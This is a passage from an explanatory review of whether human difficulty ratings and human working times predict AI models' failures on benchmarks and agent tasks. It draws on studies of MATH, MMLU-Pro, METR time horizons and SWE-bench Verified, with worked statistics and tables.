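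Kordi and colleagues also list questions whose labeled level doesn't match how hard models found them. One describes a ball rolling along the ground and asks what happens when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It has a third-grade label but was in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Conversely, a question with a postgraduate label, which asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a way of depositing thin films, was in the easiest tenth of GPQA-Extended.

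Some of these disagreements may come from inaccurate difficulty labels. In the sputtering question, the correct option is that the method "generates short, intense plasma pulses", which someone who had never heard of it could guess from the word "impulse". Another question, labelled as high school level, was in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro. It asks how many voters a pollster must sample for a margin of error of 2.5%. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so many high school students would probably get it wrong too.

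Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain much of the disagreement. The researchers reviewed samples from the hardest tenth of each benchmark and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of that tenth.

### Levels that agree while single problems scatter

Competition mathematics has more careful difficulty ratings than most subjects. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 models answer 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Each problem has a difficulty rating on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an American mathematics education company. The rank correlation between these ratings and the problems' fitted difficulty for models was 0.34. Using each problem's failure rate instead gave almost the same result.

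The paper also reports a different correlation, −0.52, between the problems' difficulty levels and the models' average accuracy at each level. It is negative because accuracy tends to fall as difficulty rises. There appear to be ten levels, because Spearman's formula gives −0.5152 for ten levels when the squared rank differences add up to 250. Kendall's correlation, which compares the levels in pairs, was −0.5111, or −23/45, which means that the higher level had the lower accuracy in 34 of the 45 pairs.

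With only ten points, one odd level can change the correlation a lot. If accuracy fell steadily from level to level, except that the easiest level had the lowest accuracy of all, the correlation would be −0.45. The figure of 0.34 therefore better shows how well the ratings predict the difficulty of a single problem. Even that figure may not reflect human judgment, because DeepMath's ratings may have come from a language model. *RIDE* mentions that researchers now use language models to assign ratings on this scale automatically.

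An analysis published in May 2026 seems to give more support to human ratings. Qu and colleagues used the results of 140 models released between July 2023 and September 2025 to estimate the difficulty of the problems in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems at five human-assigned levels. The median difficulty for models generally rose with the human level, both overall and within each subject, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. But the estimates varied widely within each level, and more so at the higher levels.

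Human difficulty levels can predict which groups of problems models will find harder on average, but predict the difficulty of single problems much less reliably. Suppose each of five levels contains 100 problems, average model difficulty rises by 0.5 from one level to the next on the Rasch scale, and the problems within each level have a standard deviation of 1.5. The five averages will almost always come out in the right order, because averaging 100 problems removes most of the scatter. But across single problems, the correlation between level and model difficulty will be only about 0.43. A randomly chosen level 4 problem will be harder for models than a randomly chosen level 2 problem only 68% of the time, and for neighbouring levels this falls to 59%.

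Designers can use human difficulty levels to predict that models will score lower on one large group of problems than on another, but these levels don't reliably predict whether a model will fail a particular problem.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They scored each item's difficulty as the percentage of average people expected to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

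The models' success fell as expected difficulty rose, and the two were strongly correlated except for the BLOOM models on addition. Yet the models were almost never fully reliable, even on the easiest items. After allowing for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% success on the easiest items in any of the five areas. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, so the errors on easy items, which would surprise people most, largely remained.

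These scores describe what people expect to be hard, so the study is better evidence about users' trust than about human failure rates. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose these examples individually, so the collection shows that such failures still happened but not how often.

### How a strong relationship can produce a low correlation

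Errors in measuring difficulty pull a correlation towards zero. The reliability of a set of difficulty ratings is the correlation it would have with a second set made independently in the same way. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability).

Suppose the true correlation between human and model difficulty is 0.8, the human labels have a reliability of 0.5, and the model estimates have a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.45, or about 0.54. (The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rank correlation.)

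Labels can easily be this unreliable. In the exam study by Kassab and colleagues, four judges together had a reliability of 0.53, which implies about 0.22 for a single judge. If a benchmark's labels came from single judges this unreliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.36. That is close to the 0.34 observed in *RIDE*, although nobody has published the reliability of DeepMath's ratings. If their reliability were 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.51.

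Noise can't explain all the low correlations, however. It pulls correlations towards zero but doesn't tend to make them negative, and the −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, measured across 12,032 items, is far too large to be chance. Character counts also have almost no measurement error, so the correlation is low because length is a poor proxy for difficulty in that benchmark.

Coarse difficulty labels lower the maximum possible rank correlation only slightly when the groups are equal in size. If experts sorted items perfectly into three equal groups, the correlation with the exact order could still reach 0.94, but the limit would fall to about 0.70 if they put 80% of the items into one group and 10% into each of the others.

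A narrow range of difficulty, which also affects correlations for exam judges, can do much more damage. If r is the correlation across a wide range of items, and a study uses items whose human difficulty is only u times as widely spread, the correlation becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided the scatter around the trend stays the same. A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.22 when the spread is 30% of what it was.

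Several of the mathematics results cover only a narrow range of difficulty. DeepMath consists mostly of hard problems, and Kordi and colleagues used only MATH problems from level 5, the highest level. The Putnam problems on which six models' accuracy stayed flat were all at levels 7 to 9. MATH-500 covers all five MATH levels, which may be why the human levels look more useful there. Human ratings might still separate school exercises from olympiad problems. But someone designing a hard benchmark also works within a narrow range, so the low correlations are probably more relevant to them.

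Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, solution steps and answer length predict model difficulty badly. They describe this as evidence that models and people find different things difficult. But none of the three shows how many people fail an item. They might predict human pass rates badly too, and the study has no human pass rates to test this.

Some expert difficulty labels do match how people perform. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) examined word problems from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government gives to samples of pupils. In every grade studied, pupils were more likely, on average, to correctly answer problems that experts had marked easy than ones marked hard.

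### Comparisons with people's measured results

Studies that use people's actual results avoid the problem of poor labels but still find only weak agreement on individual questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge reading tests and the SAT. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the 667 medical questions, so the human figures should be reliable.

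The researchers fitted the Rasch formula to the answers of more than 20 models to estimate how hard each question was for them. They also asked the models to rate how hard each question would be for people. These ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with human difficulty, and the difficulty estimated from the models' own answers agreed with it even less. Questions that people found hard were often trivial for the models.

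In this comparison, the difficulty estimates from models are less reliable than those from humans. Twenty-odd models are too few to distinguish the difficulty of questions that nearly all of them answer correctly, so some of the disagreement must come from noise in the fitted difficulties. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a slightly better result from a similar exercise, in which Park and colleagues fitted the Rasch formula to language models' answers and obtained a correlation of 0.35 with the questions' calibrated difficulties.

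*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), which also used NAEP questions, checked how accurately human difficulty was measured. The correlations between a language model's probability of answering correctly and the success rates that item response models predicted for pupils were rather low, and few were statistically significant. The predicted rates correlated at close to 1.0 with pupils' actual success rates, so errors in measuring human difficulty can't explain the low correlations for language models.

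The most varied comparison, *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), uses results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six kinds of task: mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, completing patterns, reasoning about what characters in a story believe or feel, and mentally rotating shapes. The researchers gave the same items in English to 22 models that can process images, running each model at least 10 times per item.

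Models and children tended to find the same ones of the six kinds of task hard, and larger, more accurate models agreed with the children more. Even the best models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. Within each kind of task, the correlations between models and children on single items were mostly positive but small.

On the mathematics items, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in pictures. Children did relatively better than models on addition. On the rotation tasks, children did better with flat shapes than with three-dimensional ones, while models did better with the three-dimensional ones. A designer relying on the children's results would have predicted fairly well which kinds of task were hard for models, but would have put counting and fractions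 in the wrong order.

An earlier study of images, *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), found both agreement and disagreement between human and model difficulty in the same data. It measured how long people need to see a picture before they can name the object in it. Viewers saw each picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, and then chose from 50 names. A picture's difficulty was the shortest time at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly. The study collected 200,382 judgments on 4,771 pictures.

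Most models were less accurate on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. The hard pictures tended to show unusual examples of an object, have poor lighting, or include objects partly hidden by others. However, people in the laboratory could name almost every picture when they had 10 seconds.

The pictures came from ImageNet, whose images are from the web, and ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes. ObjectNet's designers wanted to remove the usual regularities in such pictures. The two collections were about equally hard for people, but models did worse on ObjectNet, and for most models the gap was wider on the harder pictures. Viewing time could therefore help rank pictures by difficulty within either collection, but it did not predict that ObjectNet would be harder for models.

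People and models also share some sources of difficulty in language. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that both fail logic problems more often when the content is abstract or conflicts with their expectations. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to respond. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, sentences about reciprocal actions led people to make more mistakes and lowered the confidence of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023.

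Agreement between human and model difficulty can disappear when models improve. The newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes on the puzzle statements, so there was no order of difficulty to compare. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because both models answered every mathematics item in the comparison correctly. A stronger model's few remaining failures are also more likely to come from unusual or faulty items, so the correlation with human difficulty could fall even as the model fails fewer questions that people find easy.

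Most of the figures in this section come from models released before 2026, many of them small. The order of difficulty found by Kordi and colleagues also held for two newer Qwen3 models, whose accuracy fell from the easiest tenth of items to the hardest. But those models were also fairly small, so the result doesn't show that the order would hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why some questions are hard for only one side

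To show what makes a question harder for models than for people, researchers would have to change the suspected cause and keep the rest of the question the same. Few have done this, and some popular explanations have much better support than others.

The evidence is strongest for visual input. In *LEVANTE-bench*, the models did well on vocabulary and understanding sentences, but all of them were close to chance on the rotation tasks, which ask which of two shapes is a rotated copy and which is a mirror image. Neither changing the instructions nor using models with extra training in spatial reasoning reliably helped. Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can solve mental rotation problems, so the difficulty seems to lie in how these general models process images. The ObjectNet results also fit this explanation, because both collections showed objects from the same 50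 categories and only the photographs differed. Human difficulty is a poor guide when a task depends on seeing something precisely, and designers can anticipate this fairly easily.

Training coverage is another plausible cause. A model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so a question that is hard for people because few have studied the subject can be easy for a model if many documents discuss it. One question in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, labelled as college level, describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks for the enzyme's type. Anyone who has learned the standard enzyme classes will recognise a transferase, and those classes will have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

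Direct evidence is harder to find, since developers rarely publish their training data. Zhou and colleagues used a city's popularity to measure the difficulty of geography questions, and models did worse on less popular cities, as one would expect if models know more about places that people write about more often. But people also expected those questions to be harder, so uneven coverage would make human and model difficulty agree here. Uneven coverage separates them only where the amount of text on a subject is out of proportion to the number of people who know it.

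Tasks that depend on individual letters may be hard for models because of the way they receive text. Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. A person sees every letter in a word, but the model receives only a code for each token and must have learned how it is spelled. This would explain why a model that writes fluent essays can fail to count letters or solve a short anagram. The GPT models in the study by Zhou and colleagues failed on easy anagrams, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the same anagrams with the text split in different ways, so other causes remain possible.

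Dhar and colleagues studied translated mathematics problems, which come closer to a controlled test because only the language differed. The order of difficulty still changed a great deal between languages such as French and Telugu. Models have usually seen much less Telugu than French, and tokenisers often split Telugu words into more pieces, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training coverage from that of tokenisation. Flaws in the translations could also have contributed.

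Memorised questions also cause human and model difficulty to differ, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found unusually direct evidence of them in software tasks. The evidence in mathematics is more ambiguous. *RIDE* used a model to rewrite competition problems, and separately examined rewrites that changed a problem's presentation but not the reasoning it required. In one example about a table tennis tournament, the rewrite calls the numbers of right-handed and left-handed players R and L and states that R = 2L. The answer is still 36, but Qwen2.5-72B solved the original and failed the rewrite.

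| Difficulty of the original for models | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on surface rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Hard | 62.5% | 43.8% |

A model could show this drop because it had memorised the original problems or because it is sensitive to wording. The researchers had trained their rewriting model to produce versions that other models would find harder, so it may have learned which wordings cause trouble. Comparing old problems with ones written after the models' training would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also assumed that the rewrites were no harder for people, but didn't test this on anyone.

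A designer can often tell from reading an item whether it depends on fine visual detail or individual letters. The designer will find it much harder to tell whether the item was in a model's training data, or how much of that data covered the subject. Writing new questions reduces the risk of memorised answers, but a new question on a well-documented subject may still be far easier for a model than for the people who tried it.

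## Human working time as a predictor of difficulty for AI agents

School grade and solution length are poor guides to which individual questions a model will fail. For the longer tasks that agents carry out, the time a skilled person needs has been a much better predictor of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and compares the agents' success rates with the people's times. For some tasks, METR's researchers also estimated how long the job would take before anyone was timed. These estimates are expert predictions that can be checked, but they concern people's working time, so predicting a model's chance of success from them requires a second step.

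### From working time to a chance of success

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Their 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people between 1 second and about 30 hours.

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Say which of four file names is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
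| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor | 8 hours |

METR's staff did the tasks that take under a minute. For the longer ones, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents and mostly earned bonuses for success and speed. The researchers left out failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. A few research engineering tasks have no natural end, so the researchers set their length at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched what people achieved in about that time.

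Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

The horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the slope measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The formula looks like the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. But the difficulty here comes from timing people rather than from models' results. Each model also has its own slope, whereas in the two-parameter formula each item has its own discrimination.

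Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of about 1. With a slope of exactly 1, the formula simplifies to horizon / (horizon + human time). This gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 33% for a two-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. A designer who knows how long a new task takes people can forecast a model's chance of success without testing the model on it, if someone has measured the model's horizon on similar tasks.

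### How well length predicts success

Across the 2025 tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success, equivalent to a correlation of 0.91. This is far above the 0.34 correlation between difficulty ratings and model difficulty for the DeepMath problems. Kwa and colleagues point out that it is also higher than the average correlation between two models' results (0.73). That comparison somewhat favors human time, because averaging over many models removes the peculiarities of each one.

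The wide range of task lengths also raises the correlation between human working time and difficulty for models. Models unsurprisingly succeed more often at identifying a shell script than at speeding up a trading tool. Designers of hard benchmarks mostly work within a narrower range, such as tasks of 1 to 30 hours, which covers only about 30% of the full range on a logarithmic scale. If the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation within that range would be about 0.55 instead of 0.91, according to the formula for restricted range.

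Human time predicts difficulty for AI systems better in some parts of its range than in others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

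One possible reason for the flat stretch is that short timings include time spent on things other than the work itself. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task might take ten minutes because the work is hard or because the instructions are long, and only the first should make it much harder for a model.

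Tasks of similar length can differ a great deal in difficulty for the same model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for each of these tasks roughly matches the overall success rate but doesn't identify which tasks GPT-5 will always complete or always fail.

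Kwa and colleagues took the difference between each model's success rate on a task and the rate predicted from the task's length, then divided it by the predicted rate. The results had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. This suggests that something other than length makes tasks easy or hard for models in general, and a designer might learn to recognise it. But errors in the human times would also produce such a correlation. If METR's contractors were slow on a task, every model would appear to do surprisingly well on it.

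### The current tasks and horizons

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 are very short, and the remaining 5 are the eight-hour research engineering tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

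The suite has since become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In August, the page still gave no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. To measure a 20-hour horizon, evaluators need many tasks of about that length, and people have to do those tasks too.

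In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as ones that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The results depend more on such estimates as tasks get longer, because timing several people on a job that takes weeks is rarely practical.

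### Estimated times as recorded predictions

METR has always relied on estimates of human working time for some tasks. Kwa and colleagues used them for 21 tasks, because nobody had either attempted the task under timed conditions or succeeded at it. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's lead authors passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed of recent progress.

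In March 2026, METR checked how accurate the estimates were, using tasks that contractors had completed after a researcher estimated their length. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which for a two-hour estimate means between 30 minutes and eight hours. The true length here is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is itself uncertain when there were only one or two.

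Timing one person was a little more accurate than asking an expert. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the true length. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts should narrow that range to a factor of about 1.8.

A fourfold error in estimated task length is more likely to change the order of tasks when their true lengths are similar. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 minute and 30 hours. Estimates with errors of the size METR found would then correlate at about 0.90 with the true lengths (both as logarithms). If the lengths were instead spread between one and four hours, the correlation would be only about 0.36, even with errors of the same size.

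Errors in task length also don't cancel out at the ends of the range. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. This probably makes the best models' horizons too long. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. METR also added extra random errors to the lengths and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to lengths with no errors. This put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, but METR stresses that such an extrapolation is very uncertain.

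### What a fourfold error does to a forecast

How much an error in a task's estimated length changes the forecast depends on the model's slope, which can be calculated from two published horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans about 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks that take a little over 1 hour, a ratio of about 10. A 50% chance is even odds and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so slope × log 10 = log 4, and the slope is about 0.6.

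If a task actually takes a quarter of the estimated time, the odds of success are about 2.3 times the forecast (4 to the power 0.6). If it takes four times as long as estimated, the odds are lower than forecast by the same factor.

| Forecast | True chance if the task is four times shorter | True chance if it is four times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 20% | 36% | 10% |

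A forecast of 50% that should have been 70% is tolerable for one task among hundreds, but more serious when an evaluator has only a handful of tasks and wants to know whether a model can do each one.

The same error in estimating a task's length changes the forecast more when the slope is steeper. With a slope of 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold overestimate of the length lowers the forecast chance of success from the true 80% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's slope is also probably too shallow. The model occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve.

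METR showed that failures on short tasks flatten the curve by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes could only improve its record, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Those figures imply a slope above 0.9. At that slope, a fourfold error in a task's length would turn a forecast of 50% into about 78%. Errors in the recorded lengths also flatten the curve, because they mix easier and harder tasks at each length. The table therefore probably understates how much misjudging a task's length throws off a designer's forecast.

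### Repair times on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has a larger set of expert time estimates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the 93 developers who checked the benchmark's tasks also estimated how long each repair would take, using four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. They had to assume that the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code and would work out the solution. OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail some of the tasks, so the labels estimate how long a successful repair takes but don't show how many people could complete it.

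METR timed its own contractors on six of the tasks. Four had been estimated to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two had been estimated to take one to four hours, and both took between two and three. The tasks with longer estimates took longer on average, but the difference was smaller than estimated. Kwa and colleagues converted each band of estimates to a single number, 3.9 minutes for the under-15-minute band and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour band, a ratio of about 31. The ratio in the contractors' times was about 4.

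Six tasks is a small sample, and the contractors lacked the few hours of preparation that the estimates assumed. Learning unfamiliar code might add an hour to any repair, which would make a short task many times longer and a long one only slightly longer. If so, the developers' estimates may have been accurate for people who had already spent a few hours preparing, unlike the contractors METR timed.

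A model's horizon depends heavily on the source of the task times. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' labels. For o1, a stronger model, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. The labels gave easy tasks shorter times than contractors took, which lowered the horizons of weak models because they mostly solve easy tasks. This made progress look faster, with horizons doubling about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days for recent models on METR's tasks.

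The labels predicted well for years which groups of tasks models would find harder. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran 88 combinations of models and software on the benchmark up to September 2026. This table shows the share of tasks that seven of the models solved.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% |
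| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |

(Only three tasks are in the band over four hours, too few to show a pattern.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about five times as likely to solve a task in the shortest time band as one in the one-to-four-hour band, while GPT-5.6 Sol was almost equally likely to solve either. The developers' estimates are as accurate as before, but they can predict little about a model that solves nearly every task. The remaining failures may have little to do with task length, because Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, far fewer than the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged seriously flawed. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

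### Whose time should count

How long a software repair takes can depend heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers and contractors on a few real problems in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Maintainers fixed three of the problems in 5 minutes each, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes, though the 69-minute attempt was on a slightly different version of the task. A fourth problem took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

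The contractors' times matched the models' results better. The problem that took the contractors 93 minutes was the simplest one for the maintainers, since it involved only writing comments in ten files. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all of their roughly 30 combined attempts. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 1, the formula would have given o1 an 89% chance on a 5-minute task and a 30% chance on a 93-minute one. Both forecasts are too high for a model that never succeeded, but the 30% forecast is much closer.

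However, models and contractors were slow or failed for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and asked, for example, what bootstrapping meant. The models knew the tools but had trouble keeping track of the wider code. Contractors' times may therefore not predict models' results on other tasks, even if a few tasks were similarly hard overall for both groups.

The speed of the people timed matters for forecasting because the ratio between fast and slow workers' times varies from task to task. If maintainers were always exactly ten times as fast as contractors, timing maintainers instead would divide every task's length and every model's horizon by ten, and the forecasts would stay the same. But familiarity saves much more time on some tasks than on others, and models lack only part of what it provides.

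Mixing maintainers' times with contractors' times does more harm to forecasts. METR's horizons rest mostly on contractors' times, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A designer who has just built a task knows it as a maintainer does and will tend to estimate a maintainer's time. This familiarity makes the forecast worse, as it did for Hinds's phone experts. For example, a designer might compare the estimate with a published horizon and forecast a 50% chance of success. If a contractor would take 5 to 18 times as long, the true chance is between 28% and 15% at a slope of 0.6.

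METR's decision to drop failed attempts also means that only people who finished a task contribute to its length. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed attempts and found that the horizons rose by 28–47%. Kwa and colleagues left these attempts out because some people seemed to give up for reasons that aren't much evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. They were bored, or the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on to another task.

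ErnestScribbler also tested how the results would change if the timed people had been consistently faster or slower, by an amount typical of the differences between individuals. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon together. Human time is therefore much more reliable for measuring how fast models improve than for measuring how long a task a particular model can complete.

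A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. Applying a one-hour horizon from software tasks to office work on a screen would badly overestimate the model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success. Price ought to reflect working time reasonably well, and the METR paper's lead author wrote that he still didn't know why it failed to predict the results.

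### Tasks that are messier than their length suggests

To identify what task length leaves out, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work "messier" than a typical benchmark task and that they expected to trouble models. Examples include a fixed number of guesses, an environment that changes while the agent is working, mistakes that can't be undone and no provided way to check an answer. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

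Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8% of the rate predicted from length, so four extra points would reduce a predicted 50% to about 34%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

These scores are weaker evidence of foresight than they look, because the researchers chose the properties after watching where models struggled, and the list partly describes failures they had already seen. They warn that the scores may predict difficulty less well for models released much later. They also found that messier tasks were harder at any given time, but that success rates on them rose about as fast as on tidier ones.

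The researchers also made one task messier. The original asked how many tasks the best agent had completed according to the "AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report contained the answer.

| Version | Average human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
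| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names | 53 minutes | 50% |

When the misleading name "AR report" was removed from the task, people took more than twice as long, but o1 did better. The report was actually called the "ARA report". In the original version, o1 often searched the files for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. To predict this result, a designer would have needed to foresee how o1 would search, because intuition and human timings both suggested that the change would make the task harder.

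Human working time seems to predict difficulty for models less well when the work is open-ended. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length doesn't explain this, since reading and scoring an argument needn't take long.

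### Fitted difficulty and the unexplained remainder

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to models' results on five sets of tasks, without using human times, and then compared the fitted difficulties with METR's times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

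This result largely repeats the 2025 one, since the human times come from the same METR tasks and cover the same very wide range. A straight line can also fit the data well overall but miss a flat stretch like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Checking whether the line also fits other benchmarks is a stronger test.

On SWE-bench Verified, the times that Liu and colleagues calculated from models' results increased with each of the developers' time bands. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges from competitions, 92.3% of the calculated times were between half and twice the time the first human team or entrant took to solve the challenge, but the R² was only 0.45. The researchers also left out every challenge that no model solved, although a safety evaluator would most want to know the difficulty of those.

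*BRIDGE* also tested how well Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could estimate human times from the task descriptions. On Cybench, the two models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates varied too little and barely distinguished between the longer time bands, much like Angoff judges who rate every question as moderately hard. The paper's own method did better than both models, but it requires models' results on the tasks, so it can't replace a designer's forecast for a new task.

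In 2026, a researcher used METR's data to test whether about 25 other properties of tasks explain the variation in difficulty that length does not. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each HCAST and research engineering task and rated, for example, whether the agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training material, whether known approaches were enough, and whether a team could split up the work. The researcher then compared these ratings with how much better or worse two recent Anthropic models and two recent OpenAI models had done than the time-horizon formula predicted.

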